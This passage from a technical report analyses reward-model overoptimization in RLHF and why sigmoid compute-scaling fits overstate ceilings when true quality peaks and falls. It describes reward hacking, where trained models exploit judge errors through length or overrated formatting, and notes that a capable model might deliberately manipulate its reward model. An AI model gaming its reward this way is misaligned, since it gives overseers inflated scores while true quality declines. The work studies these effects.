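|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.06 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 85% |
| 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 4 | 61% |
| 2.7 | 7.4 | 0% |

Between 80% and 120% of the peak distance, the gain stays within about 2% of its maximum, so stopping slightly early or late loses little of the gain. Without a KL penalty, d grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, so the gain rises and falls in the same way when plotted against compute. A run that peaks at step 1,000 would be back at its starting quality near step 2,700.

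Predicting where the peak will be is harder because its location depends exponentially on α/β, so a small error in the fitted β causes a large error in the forecast. In the example, lowering β by 10%, to 0.36, moves the peak from 20 to 35 nats and raises it from 1.79 to 2.13.

The evidence is stronger for the best-of-n formula than for the PPO formula. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 responses, then used it to predict results for up to 60,000, and the prediction held. The PPO formula extrapolated well from small drift to large drift, but they had chosen it after seeing the full curves. It also fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. Replacing ln d with ln(1 + d) fixes this, but the new formula extrapolated much worse.

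They had less success fitting the proxy score. It seemed to grow roughly in proportion to d once the model had drifted far enough, but a straight line did not fit the best-of-n scores well. When they fitted the gold formulas to the proxy scores instead, the extrapolations were too low for both methods. They left the problem to future work. This makes it harder to forecast a run with a learned reward, since the proxy score is the one developers always have.

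### What moves the peak

The gold score peaked later and higher with a larger proxy reward model. In the PPO runs, Gao and colleagues could use the same α for every proxy size and change only β, which fell smoothly and roughly logarithmically with the proxy's parameter count. With α fixed, the fitted curves for all proxies pass through the same point at d = 1 and separate afterwards. Early gold scores are therefore a poor guide to which reward model can be optimized furthest before the gold score starts to fall.

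More preference data helped too, though α and β did not follow such a clean trend. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance at predicting the gold model's choices. Training on four times as many distinct comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but going over the same comparisons four times made no difference.

The size of the language model mattered less than Gao and colleagues had expected, though they tested only two sizes. The model with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score than the one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence and had almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

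More recent results on this point differ. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained models to write stories, with language models as judges. Larger judges mostly led to higher gold ratings, as in the earlier work. But with judges that reason before they choose, gold ratings peaked near step 130 for the 8-billion-parameter story-writing model, near step 320 for the 4-billion one, and near the end of a run of about 460 steps for the smaller ones. These peaks are measured in training steps rather than KL divergence, so the larger model may have peaked earlier only because it drifted faster. Nobody has yet settled how the position of the peak depends on the size of the model being trained.

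The optimisation method also changes the curve. PPO needs much more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score or to overshoot the peak. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold scores against proxy scores instead of KL divergence, the two methods looked much more alike, though PPO reached a higher peak. A KL divergence that is safe for one method may therefore be far too cautious for another.

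### What a KL penalty changes

In these experiments, the KL penalty affected the gold score only as early stopping would, but it raised the proxy score at a given drift distance. A developer who saw only the proxy score would have concluded that the penalty made training more efficient, when it had only widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores.

A strong penalty can also keep a run from reaching its peak true quality. In the story-writing experiments of Raychev and colleagues, weaker regularisation generally gave higher gold ratings over the range they tested. Early stopping would produce this pattern if the strongly regularised runs stopped too soon.

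Later work suggests that other ways of limiting drift can be more effective. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares regularly resetting the reference model, as in *DeepSeek-R1*, with a fixed penalty and a gradually weakened one. Resetting worked best, followed by the weakened penalty. The paper's explanation is that each reset keeps the model close to a region where the reward model has already proved reliable.

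*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a method that estimates which responses the reward model has enough data to judge and keeps training within that set. With a KL penalty, the gold score rose consistently only while the model stayed close to its starting point. The new method avoided overoptimization even at larger KL divergences.

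These results fit the original finding if we read it narrowly, as showing only that changing the penalty coefficient did not move the gold curve. Changing the kind of constraint can still move it, because KL divergence measures how far the model has moved but not in which direction, and a reward model can be reliable far from the start in one direction and unreliable nearby in another. The gold curve therefore depends on both the reward model and the training method.

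### Why the curve turns down

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues use two versions of it to interpret α and β.

Regressional Goodhart is the loss that comes from noise in the proxy. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Height and skill are correlated, but not perfectly, so the tallest candidates are usually not the best players. Suppose that the proxy score is quality plus independent noise, that both have a normal distribution, and that both average 0. Then

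expected quality = proxy score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)).

If the noise has half the variance of quality, every 3 extra points of proxy score bring 2 points of quality. This ratio stays the same however hard we optimize, so quality keeps rising and this kind of noise cannot make the gold curve turn down. Gao and colleagues link this noise to α. In their account, the proxy score rises roughly in proportion to d, and the amount by which its slope exceeds α reflects how much of the optimization goes into selecting noise.

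Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes the model towards responses for which the old relation between proxy and quality no longer holds. In an example from Gao and colleagues, longer answers were better throughout the reward model's training data, so the reward model may learn that longer is always better. The model trained against it then writes increasingly long answers, until extra length no longer improves them. The proxy score still rises, but quality levels off or falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the downturn, and so β, mainly to this effect. On this reading, larger reward models have a smaller β because they generalise better to unfamiliar responses. Retraining the reward model on fresh responses should help with this problem but not with ordinary noise.

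Whether noise alone can make true quality fall depends on how the noise is distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies a measure that equals the goal plus an error. With normally distributed errors, Goodhart's law is very weak. If extreme errors are common enough (a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's), the highest values of the measure are associated with lower values of the goal.

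*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves related results for language models. If error is independent of quality and extreme errors are very rare, weakening the KL penalty lets quality rise without limit, as long as quality itself has no upper limit. If errors are still independent but extreme ones are common, selecting ever higher proxy scores brings average quality back to its starting level in the limit, but not below it. This happens because a very high score then almost always comes from one huge error, which is unrelated to quality.

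Kwa and colleagues then found little sign of such extreme values in the scores of two open reward models. They conclude that the fall in Gao and colleagues' experiments probably came from a dependence between error and quality.

A variation on one of their examples shows how this can happen even when the proxy's errors average zero at every level of quality and extreme errors are rare. Let quality have a standard normal distribution. For responses within one standard deviation of the average, the proxy's errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. For all others, the proxy makes no error. Among responses with a proxy score above 1, average quality is 0.74. Raising the cutoff to 3 lowers it to 0.34, because nearly all the remaining responses are middling ones with large positive errors.

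Not every downturn should therefore be attributed to extremal Goodhart, but independent, well-behaved noise is not enough to explain one. The reward model's errors must somehow depend on the kind of response that training favours. Gao and colleagues add that a sufficiently capable model could deliberately manipulate the reward model. They considered their own models too weak to do this and warned that their formulas might break down for models strong enough to do so.

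### The same curve without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs without first building a reward model. It makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one, measured against a reference model. This seems to remove the proxy reward, and with it the risk that training exploits the proxy's errors.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, still found the same hump. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. In place of a gold score, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset. With weak constraints on drift, the models often did best after training on a quarter of the data and then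 got worse.

The PPO formula, d(α − β ln d), fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula, a quadratic in d, fitted about as well. The results therefore support a rise and then a fall in win rate as d increases, but don't show which formula describes it. The choice affects forecasts because the best-of-n curve returns to zero at twice the d of its peak, and the PPO curve at 2.7 times.

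The smallest model overoptimized almost immediately and drifted furthest under the same constraint. It also relied more on simple features such as length. IPO was less prone to overoptimization than the other two methods, and the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline in quality.

Rafailov and colleagues explain the fall by noting that preference data don't determine how much probability a model gives to responses outside the dataset. In a simple example, a prompt has three possible responses, and two labellers disagree about which of the first two is better. A model that splits its probability equally between those two minimises the DPO loss, but so does a model that always writes the third, which no labeller has seen. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of possible responses, so training can move probability to unseen ones without increasing the loss. DPO's implicit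 reward, which is part of the language model, is as unconstrained outside the data as a separate reward model would be.

### How much gain the preference data can support

Gao and colleagues had no clean rule for the effect of more preference data. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one. Under this rule, if a model's KL divergence from the starting model is capped at K, the square of the largest permitted drift distance, then the gain it can attain from M comparisons grows roughly as the square root of log M or of K, whichever is smaller.

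This result follows from a simple model with a large pool of possible responses, each with a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. (This σ is not the logistic function in the Bradley-Terry formula.) Each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. If p is high, a comparison collected for one prompt is useful for many others, whereas if p is low, most comparisons involve responses irrelevant to the prompt at hand. So p is a stylised measure of how well preference data generalise.

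For every possible way of using the comparisons, the average gain over the starting model is at most

σ √(2 min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))).

K limits the gain because concentrating on good responses increases KL divergence. If rewards are normally distributed, keeping KL divergence within K limits the rise in average reward to σ√(2K), however much the designers know about quality.

The limit set by M follows from a counting argument. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so choosing one gives only the average reward. Even with perfect knowledge of the responses in the data, the best choice is the highest of about 2pM normal draws. Its expected value grows only as the square root of the logarithm of the number of draws.

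If pM is 1,000, then ln(2,001) is 7.6, and the data ceiling, which is the most that any method could gain, is σ√15.2, or 3.9σ. With ten times as much data, pM is 10,000, ln(20,001) is 9.9, and the ceiling is 4.5σ. Ten times the labelling therefore raises the ceiling by about 14%, and raises the KL budget at which the data become the tighter limit from 7.6 to 9.9 nats.

Aouad and colleagues also show that the bound is close to attainable. They take about √(2M) responses and compare every pair to get a complete ranking. For large budgets and datasets, choosing from that ranking comes within a factor of √2 of the upper bound. They recommend letting K grow in line with log(pM), which is advice about the rate of growth because p is an idealisation that a developer has no obvious way to measure.

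Their experiments used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They increased the training data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons per prompt. They then sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, ran best-of-n for a range of n, and recorded the highest average gold score for each proxy. Finally, they fitted a + b·f(M) with four choices of f.

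For the smallest proxy, trained on noiseless labels, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variance, log M 99.0%, √M 80.3% and M 57.1%. The last two are clearly wrong, and the first two are practically tied. With noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the noiseless ones, log M fitted this proxy slightly better. For the two larger proxies, √(log M) fitted best in every setting, and with noiseless labels it was statistically significantly better than log M.

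The near-tie is unsurprising, because between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, log M and √(log M) differ by at most about 4% of the total rise when scaled to start and end at the same values. The experiments firmly support slow, roughly logarithmic growth, but the theory supports the square root more than the data do. Because a and b were free parameters, the fits test only the shape of the growth, not the height of the ceiling.

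The upper bound never falls as K grows, whereas the gold score in a real run can fall a long way. Both can be true because the bound applies to the best model within a budget. A larger budget permits every model that a smaller budget permitted, so the best model can't get worse. A training run optimizes the proxy score rather than searching for that best model, so its gold score can be anywhere below the bound, including below zero.

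The theory also shows what a proxy would need to avoid the fall. In their attainability proof, Aouad and colleagues use an ideal proxy that scores each response by its expected gold reward given the comparisons. If the data contain no information about a response, it gets an average score, so optimisation doesn't favour it. Average proxy and gold scores then agree for every model that uses only the comparisons, and both level off when the useful information runs out. Real reward models give confident scores to unfamiliar responses, and some of those scores are far too high, so training against such a model can continue past the plateau and lower the gold score.

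The bound also helps explain the PPO formula's problem near d = 0. Since K = d², the gain per unit of drift can't exceed √2 σ if rewards are normally distributed. In the formula, that gain is α − β ln d, which grows without limit as d approaches zero, so the formula must overstate the first gains of a run, whatever the values of α and β.

Aouad and colleagues used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses that imitates the ideal result of RL with a KL penalty. They did not train any language models with RL. Both methods use KL divergence more efficiently than PPO does, so a PPO run may still be improving when its KL divergence is well above log(pM). The recommended budget is therefore not a stopping rule for PPO runs.

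## What happens when a sigmoid is fitted to a curve that peaks?

The sigmoid gives a score as a function of compute, while the gold-score law gives quality as a function of drift, so comparing them requires a rule for how drift grows with compute. The derivation and worked example below are this report's own, based on the two published formulas.

### From drift to compute

Without a KL penalty, d grew roughly in proportion to steps in the PPO runs of Gao and colleagues. If every step uses the same compute, then

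d = κC,

where κ is the drift per unit of compute. Substituting this into the PPO formula gives

gold = κC(α − β ln(κC)),

which peaks at C* = exp(α/β − 1)/κ. A recipe that drifts twice as fast reaches its peak with half the compute, and the peak is just as high.

This pattern would appear if the parameters moved in a constant direction at a constant speed. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) uses the approximation KL ≈ ½ δᵀFδ, where δ is the change in the model's parameters and F is a matrix that measures how strongly each change affects the output. Under steady movement, δ grows in proportion to the number of steps, so KL grows with the square of the number of steps.

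The ScaleRL recipe has no KL term, so the natural comparison is the case without a KL penalty. Other recent recipes for rule-based rewards have also dropped the penalty, according to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

### A worked example

With the invented values α = 1, β = 0.3 and κ = 1, the gold score peaks at 3.09 when C = 10.3 and returns to zero near C = 28. If a developer measures the gold score without error at C = 1, 3 and 5 and fits a sigmoid with R_0 = 0, the three points determine the parameters as A = 5.11, B = 0.89 and C_mid = 4.88.

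| Compute C | Gold score | Sigmoid | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | fitted |
| 2 | 1.58 | 1.59 | under 1% |
| 3 | 2.01 | 2.01 | fitted |
| 5 | 2.59 | 2.59 | fitted |
| 10 | 3.09 | 3.35 | 8% too high |
| 15 | 2.81 | 3.74 | 33% too high |
| 20 | 2.03 | 3.98 | 97% too high |
| 28 | 0.01 | 4.23 | no gain left |

Between C = 1 and C = 5, the two curves are never more than 0.01 apart. Gold scores have a standard deviation of about 1, so even an average over 16,000 independent responses, the number Khatri and colleagues used for each measurement, would have a standard error of 0.008. More measurements from the same range would therefore not expose the problem.

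Beyond that range the curves separate, because a sigmoid with A above R_0 can only rise. At C = 4.88, the run has already made 83% of its maximum gain, although the fit implies that half of the gain is still to come.

The sigmoid matches the gold curve so closely at first because the gold curve is also S-shaped against log compute until it peaks. The gold curve gets steeper until C = C*/e, which is 3.8 here, and then flattens. A sigmoid also steepens and then flattens, but it is always steepest at half of its total gain, while the gold curve is steepest at 2/e, or 74%, of its peak. A sigmoid with its steepest point in the same place and at the same height would therefore have a ceiling 1.47 times the real peak. The sigmoid fitted through the three points has a ceiling 1.65 times the real peak.

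This error does not depend on the invented values, because all curves that follow the law have the same shape. A sigmoid fitted to any such curve at 10%, 29% and 48% of the compute at which it peaks has B = 0.89 and an asymptote 65% above the true peak.

### How far ahead the forecast has to be checked

Khatri and colleagues mostly tested their forecasts at twice the fitted compute. In this example, the forecast error at that point (C = 10) is 8%. On a pass-rate scale with a total gain of 0.30, that would be about 0.025, close to their margin of 0.02 for the asymptote. At four times the fitted compute (C = 20), the forecast is too high by a factor of two. Between C = 10 and C = 20, the sigmoid rises by 0.63 while the gold score falls by 1.07.

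The test result depends on where the fitted data end. The next table shows the same calculation for a shorter window (C = 1, 2 and 3.5) and a longer one (C = 1, 5 and 10).

| Last fitted point | Fitted A | Forecast and gold score at twice the compute | Forecast and gold score at four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 5.73 | 3.02 and 2.91 | 3.83 and 2.92 |
| 5 | 5.11 | 3.35 and 3.09 | 3.98 and 2.03 |
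| 10 | 3.69 | 3.39 and 2.03 | 3.55 and −4.27 |

The twofold test goes well in the first two rows because it ends before the peak or close to it. In the third row, the developer has observed the gold score almost up to its maximum, yet the forecast for twice the compute is still 67% too high. Passing a twofold test is good evidence about the fit over the compute tested, but little evidence about the next doubling.

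The fitted asymptote also falls as the window grows, from 5.73 to 5.11 to 3.69, which could serve as a warning. In the theorem-proving runs of *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, where the score could not fall, removing the last 30% of the data lowered the asymptote by only 1.6%. In the example, shortening the window by 30%, from 5 to 3.5, raises it by 12%.

Noise can easily hide that warning. Suppose the measurement at C = 5 is off by 0.05, the standard error of an average over 400 responses. If the measurement is too low, the fitted asymptote is 4.3, and if it is too high, 6.6. Shen and colleagues found the asymptote "weakly identified" in their chess runs, where a program computed the reward.

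A developer can't locate the peak precisely from early measurements, even knowing that the PPO formula is right. If the score at C = 1 is exact and the score at C = 2 is off by up to 0.05 either way, the formula's estimate of the peak ranges from C = 7 to C = 16.

One alternative is to report the best observed score. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning*, fitted the same sigmoid to maths runs, but for unstable runs that did not follow it, they used the highest score before the collapse as the ceiling. This avoids reporting a ceiling that the run never reached. With a learned reward, it works only if the developer has logged a gold score and trained past the peak, so it still requires the long run.

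### What a KL penalty does to the curve

With a strong enough KL penalty, Gao and colleagues found that KL divergence stops growing and levels off. Call the final drift distance d_max. The gold score then levels off too, at

d_max(α − β ln d_max).

With the same α and β, a run with d_max = 5 rises to 2.59 and stays there. A run with d_max = 15 rises to 3.09, then falls to 2.81 and stays there. A sigmoid can describe the first run well, and its asymptote may be an accurate forecast. The second run falls only 9% from its peak, so noisy measurements could make it look like an ordinary plateau.

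Neither plateau shows the peak of 3.09. The fitted asymptote is also the same, 2.59, whether d_max is 5 or 16.8, even though the developer should loosen the penalty in the first case and tighten it in the second.

The algebra in *EMA Policy Gradient* suggests how sensitive the plateau is to the penalty coefficient. If the reference model is fixed and the reward pushes the parameters equally hard throughout, drift stops where the reward's push balances the penalty's pull. In that approximation, d_max is inversely proportional to the coefficient. Halving the coefficient would raise d_max from 5 to 10 and the gold score from 2.59 to 3.09. Halving it again would raise d_max to 20 but lower the gold score to 2.03.

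*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) gives an example of a penalty that holds a model back. In one setting where some wrong answers earn the reward, training without a strong penalty made these answers less common. Raising the penalty coefficient to 0.3 removed that benefit and lowered accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821. The paper attributes this to the penalty keeping the model close to the starting model's mix of right and wrong rewarded answers, which helps only if training would have made the mix worse.

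Some recipes also change the reference model during training. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) combines a KL penalty with periodic resets of the reference, so that long runs can keep improving. After a reset, the logged KL measures distance from the new reference. It can stay low while the model moves further from its starting point, so a flat KL plot from such a run does not show that d has levelled off.

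### Does drift grow steadily in recent runs?

The best support for d = κC in recent recipes comes from Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*. They studied twelve RL runs without a KL term, using GRPO and two related algorithms on models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They fitted a straight line to each weight's value against the training step. For the median weight, the line explained 73% to 87% of the variance, depending on the run. Straight lines fitted the log-probabilities of tokens in a fixed set of responses about as well. In a comparison run that imitated example answers, the figure for weights was only 43%.

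If weights move in a straight line at a constant speed, then under the quadratic approximation KL grows with the square of the number of steps, as in the older PPO runs. But Wang, Liu and colleagues did not measure KL directly, and a straight line did not explain a noticeable share of the movement.

They argue that the lines are straight because a pass-or-fail reward is a very noisy signal of which tokens were useful. Over many updates the noise cancels, leaving a steady push towards the features that successful responses share. All twelve runs used verifiable rewards, so it is unclear whether this explanation carries over to a learned reward, which gives graded scores and may push in a new direction once the model being trained starts to exploit a flaw in it.

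Wang, Liu and colleagues also tried replacing training with extrapolation. They extended the line through the weights at steps 0 and 300, and results on AIME 2024, a maths competition, improved until about step 900 and then got worse. They attribute the fall to errors in the estimated direction, which grow with distance. Moving the weights steadily in one direction therefore does not guarantee steady improvement, even when a program checks the answers.

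Direct measurements of KL in GRPO-style runs are less tidy:

- In *Closing the Loop* (2026), which trains models that pass their input through the same layers repeatedly, KL rose from 0.013 to 0.084 during a successful run on school maths problems. It reached only 0.003 on a harder set. At a lower learning rate, four other runs stayed near 0.0002 after 94 to 421 steps.
- *GRPO-λ* (2025) reports higher KL than ordinary GRPO, but finds it "quite stable" during training. The paper credits a limit on how strongly bad responses can push the model.
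- *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) trains models to be less sycophantic. In its basic GRPO run, KL rose as responses became extremely short and the reward collapsed. In two improved versions, KL stayed almost flat near zero while the reward grew.
- In *Unlocking Zero-Shot Geospatial Reasoning via Indirect Rewards* (2025), which uses a KL constraint, KL fluctuated after responses reached the length limit and then settled.

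These results rule out a universal κ, because it depends at least on the learning rate and the task. In some runs, drift hardly grows after the start. Model size may also matter, because in Gao and colleagues' experiments the 6-billion-parameter model had a lower KL than the 1.2-billion-parameter one after the same number of steps. They also point out that PPO limits the change in each update, which makes KL from the starting model grow much more slowly.

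Another difficulty is that the gold-score law uses the KL of whole responses, but many GRPO logs report an average per token. *EMA Policy Gradient* explains that the log-probability ratio of a whole response is the sum of its tokens' ratios. A KL of 0.084 per token would come to about 25 nats over 300 tokens. If responses get longer during training, the KL of whole responses can rise while the logged average stays flat. Longer responses also require more compute per step, so drift that is linear in steps will not be linear in GPU-hours.

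Slower drift delays the peak and improves the forecast at a given compute, but the fitted ceiling is just as wrong. If KL grows in proportion to compute, d grows with the square root of compute. A sigmoid through the same three gold scores then has the same asymptote, 5.11, with B half as large. Doubling the compute takes d only from 5 to 7.1, where the forecast is 2% too high. The 8% error now appears at four times the compute, and the twofold error at 16 times.

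### If the gold-score law is wrong

The PPO formula's failure near d = 0 matters little for the example, because with these values the formula violates the bound from Aouad and colleagues only when d is below 0.25, and the first measurement is at d = 1. Gao and colleagues also tried d(α − βd^γ), which has a finite slope at zero. Their best fits had a small γ, which makes this formula close to the logarithmic one, so the curve still peaks.

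A more serious possibility is that the gold score does not fall. In Aouad and colleagues' theory, the best attainable gain can rise in proportion to d until the preference data run out, and then stay level. If a real run did this, a sigmoid would have roughly the right shape but would still fail to predict the ceiling from early data. Before the plateau, the gold score would follow a straight line through zero, which a sigmoid can match only with B = 1 and an infinite asymptote A. A fitting program would therefore return whatever maximum its user had set for A.

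The calculation also assumes that the reward model stays the same. Gao and colleagues work out what would happen if developers retrained it k times at equal intervals of drift. If α and β stay constant and the drift from each stage adds up, then

gold = d(α − β ln d + β ln k).

The peak becomes k times as high and comes k times as late. In the example, switching to a new reward model after every 5 units of compute would give a gold score of 10.3 at C = 20, compared with 2.03 for a single reward model. The sigmoid fitted up to C = 5 predicts 3.98 in both cases. The 10.3 is probably too high, because it depends on every new reward model bringing the same rapid early gains as the first, and Gao and colleagues expect the formula to break down when the stages are too short.

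## What would the asymptote and the efficiency exponent measure?

The three numbers in a sigmoidal fit describe a recipe and a score together. Cheng and colleagues took a single training run, on maths and code, and fitted the curve to its results on five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | A | B | C_mid (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (maths) | 0.904 | 1.00 | 590 |
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 0.466 | 1.56 | 830 |
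| AIME 2025 (maths) | 0.358 | 0.96 | 1,120 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 0.762 | 1.19 | 1,170 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 0.485 | 0.59 | 8,930 |

Every row uses the same recipe and model, and each A is a share of problems solved. But with a learned reward, the meaning of A depends on whether developers plot the proxy score, a gold score or a win rate, and on whether a KL penalty limits drift.

### The proxy score on held-out prompts

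The closest equivalent to the original method is to plot the training judge's average score on held-out prompts. A is then the score the recipe would approach with unlimited compute. A model can raise this score by doing better work or by exploiting the judge's errors, and the fit combines the two gains. B and C_mid describe how quickly the combined gain grows with compute.

In an invented example, a rubric score rises from 0.50 to 0.90. Better answers contribute 0.20 of the rise, with a midpoint of 1,000 GPU-hours, and a formatting habit that the judge overrates contributes the other 0.20, with a midpoint of 4,000. Both have B = 2. By 2,000 GPU-hours the answers have made 80% of their real improvement, and most of the later rise comes from the habit. But a single sigmoid with A = 0.90, B = 1.28 and C_mid = 2,000 stays within 0.02 of the total throughout, so the curve looks like one recipe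 improving rather slowly. If most recipes can reach nearly the maximum score from a judge, as in the rubric runs of Yang and colleagues, they will all have nearly the same A.

Testing on held-out prompts exposes memorisation, but not errors in the reward. A model that gets credit for a neat opening summary can write one for any new prompt, and the same judge will credit it again. Yang and colleagues graded their medical model on 1,000 benchmark prompts that it had never trained on. The score from the judge used in training climbed to 72%, while the score from a stronger judge peaked at 31.2% and then fell.

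*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports the same divergence on test prompts for a 2-billion-parameter model trained against a reward model. After one pass through the training data, the model won 0.4% of comparisons with its starting point on a public benchmark, where another company's model judged the answers. Its answers had more than doubled in length.

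Testing a reward model on held-out preference data has a similar limitation, because it tests the model on the kind of responses that labellers compared, not on the kind that training will produce. Raychev and colleagues trained story-writing models against successive checkpoints of one judge. According to their gold evaluator, the checkpoint with 79.2% accuracy on held-out pairs led to better stories than a later one with 82.3%.

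Finding errors in the reward therefore requires a different judge, but that judge may still miss them if it uses the same rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates mistakes in applying a rubric from gaps in the rubric. Stronger judges reduced the mistakes. But when the rubric left out important failures, judges that used it preferred the RL-trained model, while judges without it preferred the base model.

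### The gold score before its peak

If developers fit only the rising part of a gold score, the fitted asymptote A predicts a plateau that never occurs. In the earlier worked example, A was 65% above the real peak.

B and C_mid also depend on how much of the rise the fit includes. In that example, moving the end of the fit from 3.5 to 5 to 10 units of compute raises B from 0.85 to 0.89 to 1.14 and lowers C_mid from 6.2 to 4.9 to 2.4. The run appears more efficient the longer it lasts, because the fitted curve matches the flattening before the peak by levelling off toward a nearby ceiling.

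An early midpoint is also less clearly an advantage with a learned reward. Doubling the speed of drift halves C_mid, but the peak comes earlier too, so further training does harm sooner. When a program checks the answers, an earlier midpoint simply saves compute.

### The gold score under a KL penalty

When a KL penalty makes the gold score level off, A records where the drift stopped. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, use a standard result that shows why. The model that maximises average reward minus γ times the KL divergence is

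π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/γ),

where π₀ is the starting model, r the reward and γ the penalty coefficient. The loss function, the batch size and the normalisation of advantages do not appear in the formula. If every recipe trained all the way to this optimum with the same reward model and penalty, all would have the same A, for the proxy and the gold score alike. They would differ only in how fast they got there.

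Suppose the starting model's rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation s. At the optimum, the average reward is higher by s²/γ and the KL divergence is s²/(2γ²). With s = 1 and γ = 0.5, the gain is 2 and the KL divergence is 2 nats. With γ = 0.25, the gain is 4 and the KL divergence is 8 nats. Halving γ doubles the possible gain in proxy score with the rest of the recipe unchanged.

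Real runs may stop well short of the optimum, but the regularisation coefficient still strongly affects their results. When Raychev and colleagues lowered it in DPO from 0.1 to 0.002, the highest gold rating rose from 357 to 1,122 Elo points. When Fu and colleagues raised the KL coefficient in PPO from 0.01 to 0.1, the proxy score fell while the win rate rose. These results are compatible if the strongly regularised DPO runs stopped before the peak in quality and the weakly penalised PPO run went past it. In both cases, differences in the asymptote would mostly have reflected differences in the penalty.

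### A win rate against a fixed opponent

Developers can also use a judge to compare each response with one from a fixed opponent, often the starting model, and plot the share of comparisons that the trained model wins. This share starts near 0.5 if the opponent is the starting model. A is the share that the trained model would eventually win under that judge.

If the judge is the reward model used in training, the win rate is the proxy score on a different scale. Fu and colleagues use σ(r − r_ref) as a training reward, where r_ref is the score of a reference response. By the Bradley-Terry formula, this is the reward model's estimate of the chance that the response would beat the reference. Capping the reward at 1 helps stabilise training, but the win rate can still approach 1 because the policy has learned to exploit the reward model.

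When a separate judge decides the wins, the win rate is a gold score, which can peak and then fall. It can also be wrong. The gold evaluator used by Raychev and colleagues was trained on Reddit votes and agreed with 79% of the votes on held-out pairs of human-written stories. It rated models trained with judges that answer immediately higher than those trained with judges that reason first. In two settings, the leads at the highest-rated checkpoints were 135 and 269 Elo points, which imply win rates of about 69% and 82% on the usual Elo scale.

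A different judge compared stories from those checkpoints on 40 prompts per setting. The favoured model won 17 times (43%) in the first setting and 25 times (63%) in the second. The samples are small, but both win rates are well below what the ratings imply. In the first setting, 94% of the favoured model's stories opened with the same line.

Win rates also depend on the opponent, and against a weak one they cluster near 100%. If two recipes level off with leads of 4 and 6 over the opponent on the reward model's scale, their win rates are 98.2% and 99.8%, which count as a tie under the 0.02 margin used by Khatri and colleagues. In one of their evaluations, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues count a response as a win for helpfulness only if it beats the 85th percentile of the starting model's responses, which leaves more room for differences to show.

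### Units and transformations

Rescaling or shifting the score is harmless. If the new score is a times the old one plus b, with a positive, the curve becomes

aR_C + b = (aR_0 + b) + a(A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

If the plotted reward R is rescaled to aR + b, A becomes aA + b, while B and C_mid stay the same. For example, Khatri and colleagues train with a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, but plot the pass rate. Plotting the average reward instead would change A from 0.610 to 0.220 and leave B at 1.92 and C_mid at 2,542 GPU-hours. The margin of error on A would double to 0.04, and the search grid for A, which starts at 0.450, would have to start lower.

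Such changes may not affect training. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, so any positive factor shared by all responses to a prompt cancels out, as Yang and colleagues prove for their rubric scores. Two runs that train identically can therefore have different asymptotes in their logs.

A curved transformation changes all three parameters. Suppose every response leads the opponent by the same amount, and this lead rises from 0 towards 4 along a sigmoid with B = 1 and C_mid = 1,000. The win rate, σ(lead), then rises from 0.50 towards 0.98. It is halfway there when the lead is 1.05, after 356 GPU-hours instead of 1,000. A sigmoid with that midpoint and the same slope there has B = 1.23, so the same run looks faster and steeper when the vertical axis is win rate.

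Curved transformations can also change which recipe ranks higher. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues point out that an increasing transformation preserves the ranking of individual responses but not necessarily the ranking of averages. Suppose one recipe's responses all lead the opponent by 1, while half of another's lead by 6 and half trail by 2. The second recipe has a higher average lead than the first (2 against 1) but a lower win rate (56% against 73%).

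The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that a raw reward-model score, unlike a pass rate, is unbounded. A rise of 2.3 takes a response's chance of beating the reference from 50% to 91%, or from 99% to 99.9%. The score can therefore keep rising long after the differences have stopped mattering.

This makes A hard to identify. Far below its midpoint, the sigmoid is approximately

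R_0 + (A − R_0)(C/C_mid)^B.

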